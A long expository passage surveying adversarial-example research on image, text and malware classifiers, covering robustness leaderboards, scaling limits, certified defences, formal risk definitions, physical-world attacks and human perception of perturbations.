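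Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust networks' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Even the network with the CIFAR-10 robustness record classifies only 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

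### Would more computing solve it?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the current record and estimated how much further the same approach could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images each, and fitted formulas to the results. The simplest form is

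loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants that the team estimated. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays. Poor-quality images raise both B and E.

According to the formula, the previous record-holding network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. With the same amount of computing, the team trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and beat the record by about one percentage point. Their largest run, on 300 million generated images, reached 73.71%.

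Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which the team estimated would keep 25,000 of the fastest chips then available busy for roughly 3,000 years. The record network used a little over 10^21, so the forecast extends the curve to hundreds of millions of times more computing than anyone had tried. It also assumes that the training methods and the type of network stay the same. The computing estimate is good evidence that simply enlarging the 2024 recipe won't work, but the exact accuracy limit is much less certain.

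To find out what might explain the ceiling, the team examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label the altered images. The people labelled about 64% correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network.

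If people could label all the other test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is only suggestive, because three raters from the team are a small sample and people also misread more than a tenth of these pictures before the attack.

The attack also targeted the network rather than people, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them.

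Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The benchmark therefore understates how well the network does on valid pictures, but most of the network's failures are still on pictures people can recognize.

Later attempts have not clearly improved on the record. MeanSparse, also from 2024, suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. Bartoldson's network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack with MeanSparse added. Testers then attacked the modified network using Athalye's technique, which replaces an operation that is hard to differentiate with a smooth one when computing the gradient. RobustBench now lists its score as 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

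### Larger images and models that read text

Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3, an ImageNet network, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, which is one step on the scale of 0 to 255. The leaderboard's ImageNet budget allows changes of up to four steps, half the CIFAR-10 budget, and in 2024 the best robust networks scored just under 60%.

Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text instead of from a fixed list of classes. CLIP, a widely used example, scores how well a picture matches a caption. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note earlier work showing that CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial examples. They also started from random noise and followed the gradient towards captions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The results still looked like noise to a person, yet CLIP gave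 them match scores of at least 0.6, while real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption. This shows that training on paired pictures and text has not aligned CLIP's scores with human judgment, although the pictures are not adversarial examples because they were not made from natural images.

Some newer agents combine a vision-language model with tools such as a web browser. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with an accompanying testing program, cites work that found systematic weaknesses in how these agents interpret images and use tools when an attacker alters their inputs. Attackers can also manipulate language models through text, but the results of text attacks are hard to compare with those of image attacks because text has no agreed equivalent of a small change to every pixel.

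### What can be proved

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget will alter a classifier's answer on a given image. It holds against every attack, including those not yet invented. Computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for simple networks, as Croce and colleagues point out, so methods for large networks prove a lower bound on it instead.

Randomised smoothing does this for almost any classifier f. The defender adds independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, asks f for a label, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that its answer stays the same everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

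R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here p_A is the probability that f returns the most common label on a noisy copy, p_B is the probability that it returns the second most common label, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If p_B is 1 − p_A, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 if f returns the most common label 90% of the time, and 1.16 if it does so 99% of the time.

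The proof works because a small shift of the image shifts its noisy copies by the same amount, so the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily. In the worst case, the copies that get the winning label all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker shifts the image perpendicular to that boundary, toward the other side. A shift of length r then lowers the winning probability from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

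The defender has to estimate p_A by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is above about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A larger σ extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to classify.

On ImageNet, Cohen's team certified correct answers for 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and co-workers reached 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. These figures aren't directly comparable with the robust accuracies in the table because the limits on the attacker's changes are very different. For a 224 × 224 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is enough to change every pixel value by only about a third of a step on the 0 to 255 scale, while the leaderboard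 allows four steps.

Other methods prove guarantees for the ℓ∞ box directly. RobustBench lists one small CIFAR-10 network with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leaderboard gives no proved figure for the network at 73.71%, so that network's true robust accuracy could be lower by an unknown amount.

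## The perturbation ball and three definitions of a successful attack

RobustBench counts an attack on a photograph of a frog as successful if the network gives the altered picture any label other than "frog", without checking what the altered picture shows. Skipping the check seems harmless here, because a picture changed by at most eight steps per pixel value nearly always still shows a frog. With other data, the same rule can count a correct label as a successful attack. For example, adding two words to an advertisement might turn it into a genuine invitation, and if a spam filter then changed its label, the new label would be correct.

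Proofs about adversarial attacks require an exact definition of a successful attack. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three definitions in common use and notes that researchers often don't state which one they are using. A classifier with the best possible score under one definition can have the worst possible under another.

### The formal model

The model adds an attacker to PAC learning, which has a distribution D, a target function c and a hypothesis h. The attacker sees an input x drawn at random from D and may replace it with any point z in B_ρ(x), the perturbation ball of radius ρ around x. The ball includes x itself, so the attacker can leave the input unchanged.

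Diochnos and colleagues give the attacker full knowledge of h, c and D and unlimited computing time. An attack therefore counts as possible whenever a suitable z exists, even if no practical method could find it. This attacker is stronger than the one in a white-box experiment, who doesn't have the true labels of altered inputs.

The risk is the probability that an attack on a random input can succeed. The three definitions differ only in what they compare h(z) with:

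prediction-change risk = Pr over x drawn from D of [some z in B_ρ(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x)]

constant-in-the-ball risk = Pr over x drawn from D of [some z in B_ρ(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x)]

exact-in-the-ball risk = Pr over x drawn from D of [some z in B_ρ(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z)]

For prediction-change risk, the attacker only has to make the classifier change its answer, whether or not the first answer was right. For constant-in-the-ball risk, the attacker needs an answer that differs from the true label of the original input. For exact-in-the-ball risk, the attacker needs a point where the classifier's answer differs from that point's own true label. If ρ = 0, the ball contains only x, so prediction-change risk is zero and the other two risks equal the ordinary error of h.

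Researchers use all three definitions. According to *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), Szegedy's team and much of the later work used prediction change. Mądry's adversarial training uses the original label y throughout the ball, which makes it a constant-in-the-ball method. Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. chose exact-in-the-ball risk for their theorems.

### Two bits and one flip

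Suppose inputs have two bits and the target function is c = x₁ AND x₂, so the true label is 1 for the string 11 and 0 for the other three. All four strings are equally likely, and the attacker may flip one bit.

A classifier that always answers 0 has a prediction-change risk of 0 because its answer never changes. Its constant-in-the-ball risk is 1/4 because it disagrees with the original input's label only when that input is 11. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is 3/4 because the attacker can reach 11, the only string the classifier gets wrong, from 11, 10 and 01.

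If the classifier is identical to c, one flip can change its answer from 1 to 0 at 11, and from 0 to 1 at 10 and 01. Only 00 is safe, because it is two flips from 11. The prediction-change risk is therefore 3/4. The constant-in-the-ball risk is also 3/4, because the classifier always labels the original input correctly. The exact-in-the-ball risk is 0, because the classifier labels every string correctly.

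| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction-change risk | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| x₁ AND x₂ (correct) | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| x₁ alone | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

The classifier in the last row copies the first bit and is wrong only at 10. It has the same ordinary error and exact-in-the-ball risk as the classifier that always answers 0. Its constant-in-the-ball risk is four times as high, because flipping the first bit always changes its answer. Gourdeau and colleagues describe exact-in-the-ball risk as a matter of fidelity to the target function and constant-in-the-ball risk as a matter of sensitivity to changes in the input.

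Of these three classifiers, the one that ignores its input has the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that this happens for an AND of any number of bits, k, when inputs are uniform and the attacker can flip one bit. The correct classifier's answer can change if all k bits are 1 or if exactly one of them is 0, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is (k + 1)/2^k. The classifier that always answers 0 has a risk of 1/2^k. For k = 10 these risks are about 1.1% and 0.1%, so the correct classifier still ranks below the constant one, but the difference is small.

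### Parity functions

The difference does not shrink for parity functions. A parity function counts the 1s in a chosen set of bits and returns 1 if the count is odd. Computers use parity to detect transmission errors, because flipping any one of the chosen bits changes the result.

For the same reason, a perfectly correct parity classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 under every distribution if the attacker can flip even one bit. Its prediction-change risk is also 1, but its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0. On uniform inputs, a classifier that always answers 0 has a prediction-change risk of 0, a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1/2 and an exact-in-the-ball risk of 1. It misclassifies half the strings, and every input is at most one flip away from a misclassified string.

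Parity is an extreme case, but much simpler functions, such as decision lists, have the same problem. A decision list is a series of rules tried in order. If a list begins "if x₁ is 1, answer 0; otherwise, if x₂ is 1, answer 1", then flipping x₁ changes the true label of every string where x₂ is 1. Half of uniform inputs have x₂ equal to 1, so the correct classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of at least 1/2, whatever the remaining rules are.

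Under the uniform distribution, every string can occur, and the one-flip balls around the strings overlap and connect the whole cube. A classifier with zero constant-in-the-ball risk must give each ball a single label, so it must give the whole cube the same label. A classifier can use both labels and still have zero risk only if every input labelled 0 is more than 2ρ flips from every input labelled 1.

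### The comparison on monotone conjunctions

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on monotone conjunctions, which are ANDs of one or more unnegated bits, such as x₁ AND x₅ AND x₈. An attacker who can query such a classifier can find which bits it uses by submitting the string of all 1s with a different bit set to 0 each time. With 100 bits, that takes 100 queries.

Besides risk, they calculated robustness, the average number of flips an attacker needs on a uniformly random input. Write |h| for the number of bits in the classifier's conjunction and |c| for the number in the target's. To change the classifier's answer from 0 to 1, the attacker has to turn on every one of its |h| bits that is off, which is half of them on average. If they are all on already, one flip changes the answer from 1 to 0. Prediction-change robustness is therefore exactly

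|h|/2 + 2^(−|h|).

Constant-in-the-ball robustness lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2. Exact-in-the-ball robustness is infinite if h = c, and otherwise lies between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1. Under the other two definitions, a learning algorithm can make its classifier look more robust by adding bits to the conjunction, even bits unrelated to the true label.

One common algorithm, FIND-S, tends to do this. It starts with the conjunction of all the bits. For each training example labelled 1, it removes the bits that are 0 in that example, since the target cannot contain them. Diochnos and colleagues ran it on strings of 100 bits with 7,232 training examples, enough to guarantee an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. They tried 30 target sizes, with 500 runs for each, and estimated robustness after each run from another 10,000 random strings.

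When the target has 20 bits, only about one string in a million has the label 1. The training set almost never contains such a string, so FIND-S almost always returns its starting conjunction of all 100 bits. This classifier is wrong on about one string in a million. Its robustness is about 50 flips under the prediction-change and constant-in-the-ball definitions, but about 10 under the exact-in-the-ball definition.

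In a typical random string, about ten of the target's 20 bits are already on. When the attacker turns on the other ten, the true label becomes 1, but the classifier still answers 0 because many of its 80 unnecessary bits are off. This isn't a success under the prediction-change definition, since the classifier gave the same answer as before. It isn't a success under the constant-in-the-ball definition either, since 0 was the right label for the original string. From any starting string, 21 flips are enough to produce a true error, while making the classifier's answer differ from the original label can take all 100.

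The gap depends on the learning algorithm. The team also tested the Swapping Algorithm, which improves a conjunction step by step by adding, removing or exchanging bits. At the accuracy they required, its conjunction has at most eight bits. With a 20-bit target, the conjunction is therefore smaller than the target, and all three robustness values are nearly equal, at about four flips. When the target had eight bits or fewer, FIND-S found it exactly, and exact-in-the-ball robustness was infinite.

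These experiments use uniform inputs and targets that are almost always 0, so we can infer little about photographs or emails from the size of the gap. But the experiments show that a classifier can have a tiny test error, appear robust to 50 flips, and still be wrong about a string ten flips away. Diochnos and colleagues chose the exact-in-the-ball definition for their main theorem. They proved that on uniform strings of n bits, a number of flips proportional to √n is enough to make almost any imperfect classifier fail.

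### When the definitions agree

The three definitions agree on an input x if the classifier labels x correctly and no point in its ball has a different true label. Then h(x) = c(x) = c(z) for every z in the ball, so comparing h(z) with any of the three gives the same result.

If the conditions fail on only a few inputs, the risks are still close. Prediction-change and constant-in-the-ball risk can differ only on inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. The CIFAR-10 record holder classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, so its gap on the test set is at most 6.32 percentage points. Constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball risk can differ only on inputs whose true label changes somewhere in the ball. In the two-bit example, this happens for three of the four inputs, which is why the risks there differ so much.

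Diochnos and colleagues give images as a case where the conditions hold. If the target function is a person's judgment, an altered picture that looks the same to a person as the original keeps its true label. The usual perturbation budgets are small enough that the two pictures plausibly do look the same.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that in four image datasets, pictures from different classes are much farther apart than the budgets experimenters typically use. Suppose any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, and an attacker moves a picture by less than r. The altered picture is then less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so a classifier that picks the nearest class would still be right. Its constant-in-the-ball risk would be zero at budgets below r. This proves only that a robust and accurate classifier exists,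 not that training can find one, because this classifier measures distances to every picture the distribution could produce, not just to those in a training set.

The distances also cover only collected pictures, so they don't establish whether the other pictures in a ball keep the same label. Gourdeau argues that this assumption generally holds for CIFAR-10, where a boat is far from a dog, but may not hold for MNIST, where a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8 and some digits could already be read as either a 1 or a 7. Even with CIFAR-10, Bartoldson's raters found attacked pictures that no longer clearly showed the labelled object.

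The conditions also affect how to interpret theorems about adversarial examples. Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2018 that small changes can alter any classifier's prediction when inputs follow a bell-curve distribution. Diochnos and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the classifier mislabels the altered input. If the true label changes too, the theorem may apply even to a classifier that makes no mistakes.

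### The case for each definition

The main argument for the exact-in-the-ball definition is that it gives a perfect classifier zero risk, whatever the budget and the distribution. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, a larger budget eventually favours a classifier that gives every input the same label. When the ball covers the whole cube, the best possible classifier is a constant under that definition, but it is still the target function under the exact-in-the-ball definition. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact-in-the-ball definition because they want the attacker's power to come from real disagreements between h and c.

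The disadvantage is that these disagreements can occur where there are no data. Suppose every input that ever occurs is 00, and the target function is c = x₁. A classifier that always outputs 0 is then correct on every input that occurs. Its constant-in-the-ball risk is 0, but its exact-in-the-ball risk with one flip is 1, because the attacker can produce 10. The learner could not have learned from any number of examples that 10 has the label 1. This difficulty is important in theorems about learning on the cube. The exact-in-the-ball risk is also hard to measure in practice, because doing so requires true labels for altered inputs, which experimenters usually don't have.

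Measuring constant-in-the-ball risk requires only the classifier and labelled examples. For instance, a robust accuracy of 73.71% means a measured constant-in-the-ball risk of 26.29% on the test set. A learner can also use the definition to create training data by giving every point in a training example's ball that example's label. Proofs that certain function classes are robustly learnable rely on this step, and Gourdeau and colleagues note that they do not carry over to the exact-in-the-ball definition.

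The definition also works when there is no target function, as when the same list of words can come from both spam and legitimate mail. We can then draw an input and its label together as a pair (x, y) and ask whether some z in the ball has h(z) ≠ y.

Sometimes we want the classifier to return the original input's label. In Biggio's PDF experiments, a malicious file stayed malicious no matter how many keywords the attacker added. If a faulty sensor or transmission line corrupts an input, the task is to recover the label of the uncorrupted input. Diochnos and colleagues call this definition "corrupted instance" and say the name fits that goal particularly well.

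Constant-in-the-ball risk is the sensible choice for image experiments at the usual perturbation budgets, since true labels rarely change within the ball and nobody could label every altered image. It works poorly for uniform inputs on the cube, where true labels change in a large share of the balls even for very simple targets. Gourdeau also thinks the choice of definition should depend on the problem, and suggests that other definitions might better reflect practice.

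Several such definitions already exist. Suggala and colleagues count an attack as successful only if h(z) differs from both c(x) and c(z). With two labels, the attacker must therefore leave the true label unchanged and still get a wrong answer. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) includes a loss of this kind. On the two-bit example, this definition gives the correct classifier a risk of 0 and the classifier that always answers 0 a risk of 1/4, which is a reasonable ranking. But it needs true labels for altered inputs too, and it ignores attacks like the one on FIND-S, where the true label changes but the classifier's answer does not.

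The same paper describes a one-sided loss for cases such as loan applications, where an applicant whom the bank would rightly approve has no reason to change anything. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) instead proposes an adaptive loss that varies the size of the ball with the distance between the classes, so the classifier doesn't have to keep its answer constant where the true label changes nearby.

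### Whether anyone can compute the loss

A classifier's loss on a single example depends on whether the ball contains a successful attack. On the Boolean cube, a program can check this by trying every string in the ball. For the constant-in-the-ball loss, it runs the classifier on each string and compares the output with the original example's label. For the exact-in-the-ball loss, it also needs the true label of each string. Theorists therefore often assume a membership query oracle, which returns the true label of any input the learner chooses. Even in the earlier example of a 1,000-word list and three flips, checking one email could require labels for all 167 million strings in the ball.

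For real space, Gourdeau and colleagues first consider the case where every coordinate is a fraction. A program could list the infinitely many points of the ball one by one, query their labels, and stop when it found a disagreement between h and c. If there were none, it would run forever, so it could never report that the classifier was safe. With arbitrary real numbers, the program cannot even list the points, and it is unclear how to evaluate either loss in general.

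The risk may not be well defined. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) points out that taking the worst loss over uncountably many points can produce a function that is not measurable, so its average over the inputs may be undefined. The paper gives conditions that rule this out.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) mostly uses 1-Lipschitz networks, whose list of scores never moves farther than the input does. If we measure both distances in ℓ2, an input change of length ε can reduce the correct class's lead over another class by at most √2 × ε. If its lead over every other class at x is larger than that, no attack within the budget can succeed, and one run of the network is enough to prove it. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive, so the method gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

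The ball around a stored image contains finitely many images, because each pixel value has only 256 possible settings. The constant-in-the-ball loss of an image classifier is therefore computable in principle, but in practice there are too many images to try them all. Computing the exact-in-the-ball loss would also require a person to label every image in the ball.

*On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) shows that being able to evaluate the robust loss is neither sufficient nor, in general, necessary for a computable robust learning algorithm to exist. Gourdeau's guarantees for learning on the cube also do not require the algorithm to calculate or estimate its own exact-in-the-ball risk.

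## Where the ball fails to describe real attackers and human eyes

The perturbation-ball model assumes that attackers make only small changes, and usually also that these changes don't matter to a person. Few real attackers are limited to small changes, and the usual perturbation budget on MNIST is large enough to turn some digits into others.

### Attackers who don't need small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with changes nobody would notice, and found none. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can write an advertisement from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A thief with a stolen phone can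 show its face recognition system anything. Subtlety might help some attackers, but they can make a cruder change if a subtle one fails.

Papers on defences often use the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method works from every angle and takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

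In a "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model misclassifies one. Adversarial training often makes this attack easier. The most robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered test images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so the attacker would need about 16 tries on average instead of 200.

One of the paper's own authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with his colleagues about how to weigh such errors. He argued that security depends on whether attackers can easily find an error, repeat it and transfer it to other models, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear. If a share p of inputs are attacks, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall when

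p × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − p) × (accuracy lost on other inputs).

Of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the robust one is more accurate overall once more than about 7.3% of inputs are attacked, assuming the ordinary one gets every attacked image wrong. In an example from the paper that uses different models, the threshold is 7.1%.

This calculation assumes that attackers stay inside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues tested attacks outside it on Mądry's MNIST network, which resists most changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of how it worked.

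### Printed photographs, a turtle and a stop sign

Attackers who alter physical objects can make large changes, but they can't set exact pixel values, because lighting, distance and the camera all affect the picture. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and classified the cropped photographs with Inception v3. The table shows its accuracy at a budget of 16/255, with 102 randomly chosen images for each attack.

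| Attack | Accuracy on image files | Accuracy on photographs of printouts |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Repeated steps away from the correct class | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% |

Accuracy on photographs of the unaltered pictures was between 71% and 80%. The attack that worked best on the digital files was the least effective after the pictures were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that it relied on finer changes, which this process is more likely to destroy.

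An attacker can allow for the effects of printing in advance. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test on six images with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Ordinary attacks failed because of the printing, but when the attack computed its loss from the network's outputs on the photographs, accuracy fell to zero in many cases.

Solid objects are harder, because the camera may see them from any side. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, looked for a surface pattern x′ that maximises

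E[log P(target | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here t is a random view of the object, with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and E is the average over views. P is the probability the network gives the attacker's chosen label. The second term penalises the colour difference d between the altered and original objects, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Unlike a ball, the penalty sets no fixed limit on the change.

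A 3D-printed turtle had a pattern meant to make Inception v3 label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the network labelled it a rifle 82% of the time, something else wrong 16% of the time and a turtle 2% of the time. A 3D-printed baseball with a pattern meant to make the network label it an espresso got that label in 59% of photographs and another wrong label in 31%. The network labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly. In general, the more kinds of variation a pattern had to work under, the larger the change it needed.

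*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to every image taken in the lab and to 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. But *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that the attack did not work on standard detectors, which have to find a sign in a street scene as well as label it. The stickers are easy to see, and they change some pixels far more than the usual ℓ∞ budget allows. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed a less conspicuous method, which puts a sticker with small dots on the camera instead of changing the sign.

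### Files and emails that must still work

Malware must still run after the attacker has changed it, and a phishing email must still persuade its reader. The distance between the original and the changed version is a poor guide to whether either still works. One wrong byte can stop a program from running, while malware authors routinely encrypt large parts of a file without changing what it does. Gilmer and colleagues therefore find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes in the features a detector uses.

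In other data, the features constrain one another. For example, an attacker who sends more bytes over a network must also send more packets or larger ones. A ball around a record of network traffic therefore contains combinations of values that no real traffic could produce. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives such constraints as one reason gradient attacks are impractical against intrusion detectors.

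For text, a limit on the number of changed words doesn't reliably separate harmless edits from important ones. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tested DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, on several classifiers. The attack fooled logistic regression, a linear model, on 431 of the 443 emails it had labelled correctly. To do so, it changed about 22% of the words, or nine or ten in an average email. A person could still read most such emails, whereas inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Cleaning up the text before classifying it corrected 406 of the 431 errors, but the attack hadn't taken this step into account, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

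### Evidence from real attacks

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing-website detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, and the company's experts had to sort them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found evasion tricks that attackers had known for decades.

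They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems add further obstacles. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones try to block anyone who sends many queries. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise object that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is part of a larger system.

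This is good evidence that simple attacks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are absent. The samples were phishing pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. If an attacker followed the gradient far enough, the detector would classify the page as legitimate with high confidence, and nobody would check it by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

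An attacker may also get a similar result without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, but noted that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best. Gradients make the search more efficient, but the weakness exists without them.

### Digits that change inside the ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter an image's true label but not the network's answer, the opposite of ordinary adversarial examples. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the test digit within the perturbation budget. One team member also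 altered 50 digits by hand.

Forty people then labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the hand-drawn changes on 26%. With a budget of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

A classifier that always matched people's labels would therefore have a robust accuracy of at most about 79% on this sample at a budget of 0.3, because it would correctly change its label for the other 21%. Mądry's network scored 89.3% on the MNIST test set at the same budget. Some of that robustness probably comes from keeping the original label after the digit has changed. Tramèr and colleagues ran the successful attacks on a network trained by Mądry's method, and its labels never matched people's new ones, while an ordinary network's matched 33% of the time.

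Even a proof of robustness does not prevent this. Another network had a certified robust accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. It gave the original test label for 96% of the program's 100 altered digits, but matched people's labels for only 63% of them. On the hand-drawn ones, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it bounds constant-in-the-ball risk, and here the true label was not constant in the ball.

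Suppose ε* is the distance from an image to the nearest picture with a different true label. If the budget is larger than ε*, a network that is robust throughout the ball must get that picture wrong. A smaller budget avoids this problem, but a network that is robust throughout the smaller ball may still misclassify more distant pictures that show the same thing, such as a copy shifted by one pixel. A better measure of distance would rank every picture with the same label as closer than every picture with a different one. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

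With photographs, changes within the usual budgets are less likely to mislead people. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, but those changes were about three times the standard 8/255. Even at 8/255, Bartoldson's raters found some pictures unclear.

### How small changes affect people

Changes too small to alter the true label may still influence what people see. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbation budget was 32/255, large enough to notice. Each of 38 people saw pictures for about 63 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. As a control, the team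 added the same perturbations upside down, which keeps their size but spoils their effect on networks.

People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of between 4 and 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) for an experiment with the same design and number of participants, with a Cohen's d of 0.66, a medium-sized effect. Elsayed's team also showed people pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog" in a choice between cat and dog. People chose the attacker's target class more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make pictures harder to see.

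Elsayed and colleagues believed that people with unlimited time would generally not be fooled. Veerabadran's team tested this with images of cats and dogs and found an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 8.9% when the perturbations were flipped. They accept that some of the original effect may have come from perturbations hiding useful parts of the image.

Their later experiments used budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 and no time limit. In one, 389 people compared two copies of the same photograph, one perturbed towards cat, for example, and the other towards truck. They had to say which copy looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. The 95% confidence interval for how often they picked the copy that networks would pick was 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. At 2/255 they picked it 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the images.

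Other researchers have disputed how much people and networks agree. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often guess how a network will label a strange image, such as one resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* controlled for the choice of images and answers, and found that this agreement fell almost to chance and that people seemed to guess from features such as colour. The two-copy experiment guards against some of these problems, because people chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed.

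Small perturbations therefore seem to affect people, but choosing one of two nearly identical pictures 52% of the time is very different from mistaking a cat for a truck. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made few errors when classifying single pictures, even with perturbations of 16/255.

### The ball as a minimum test

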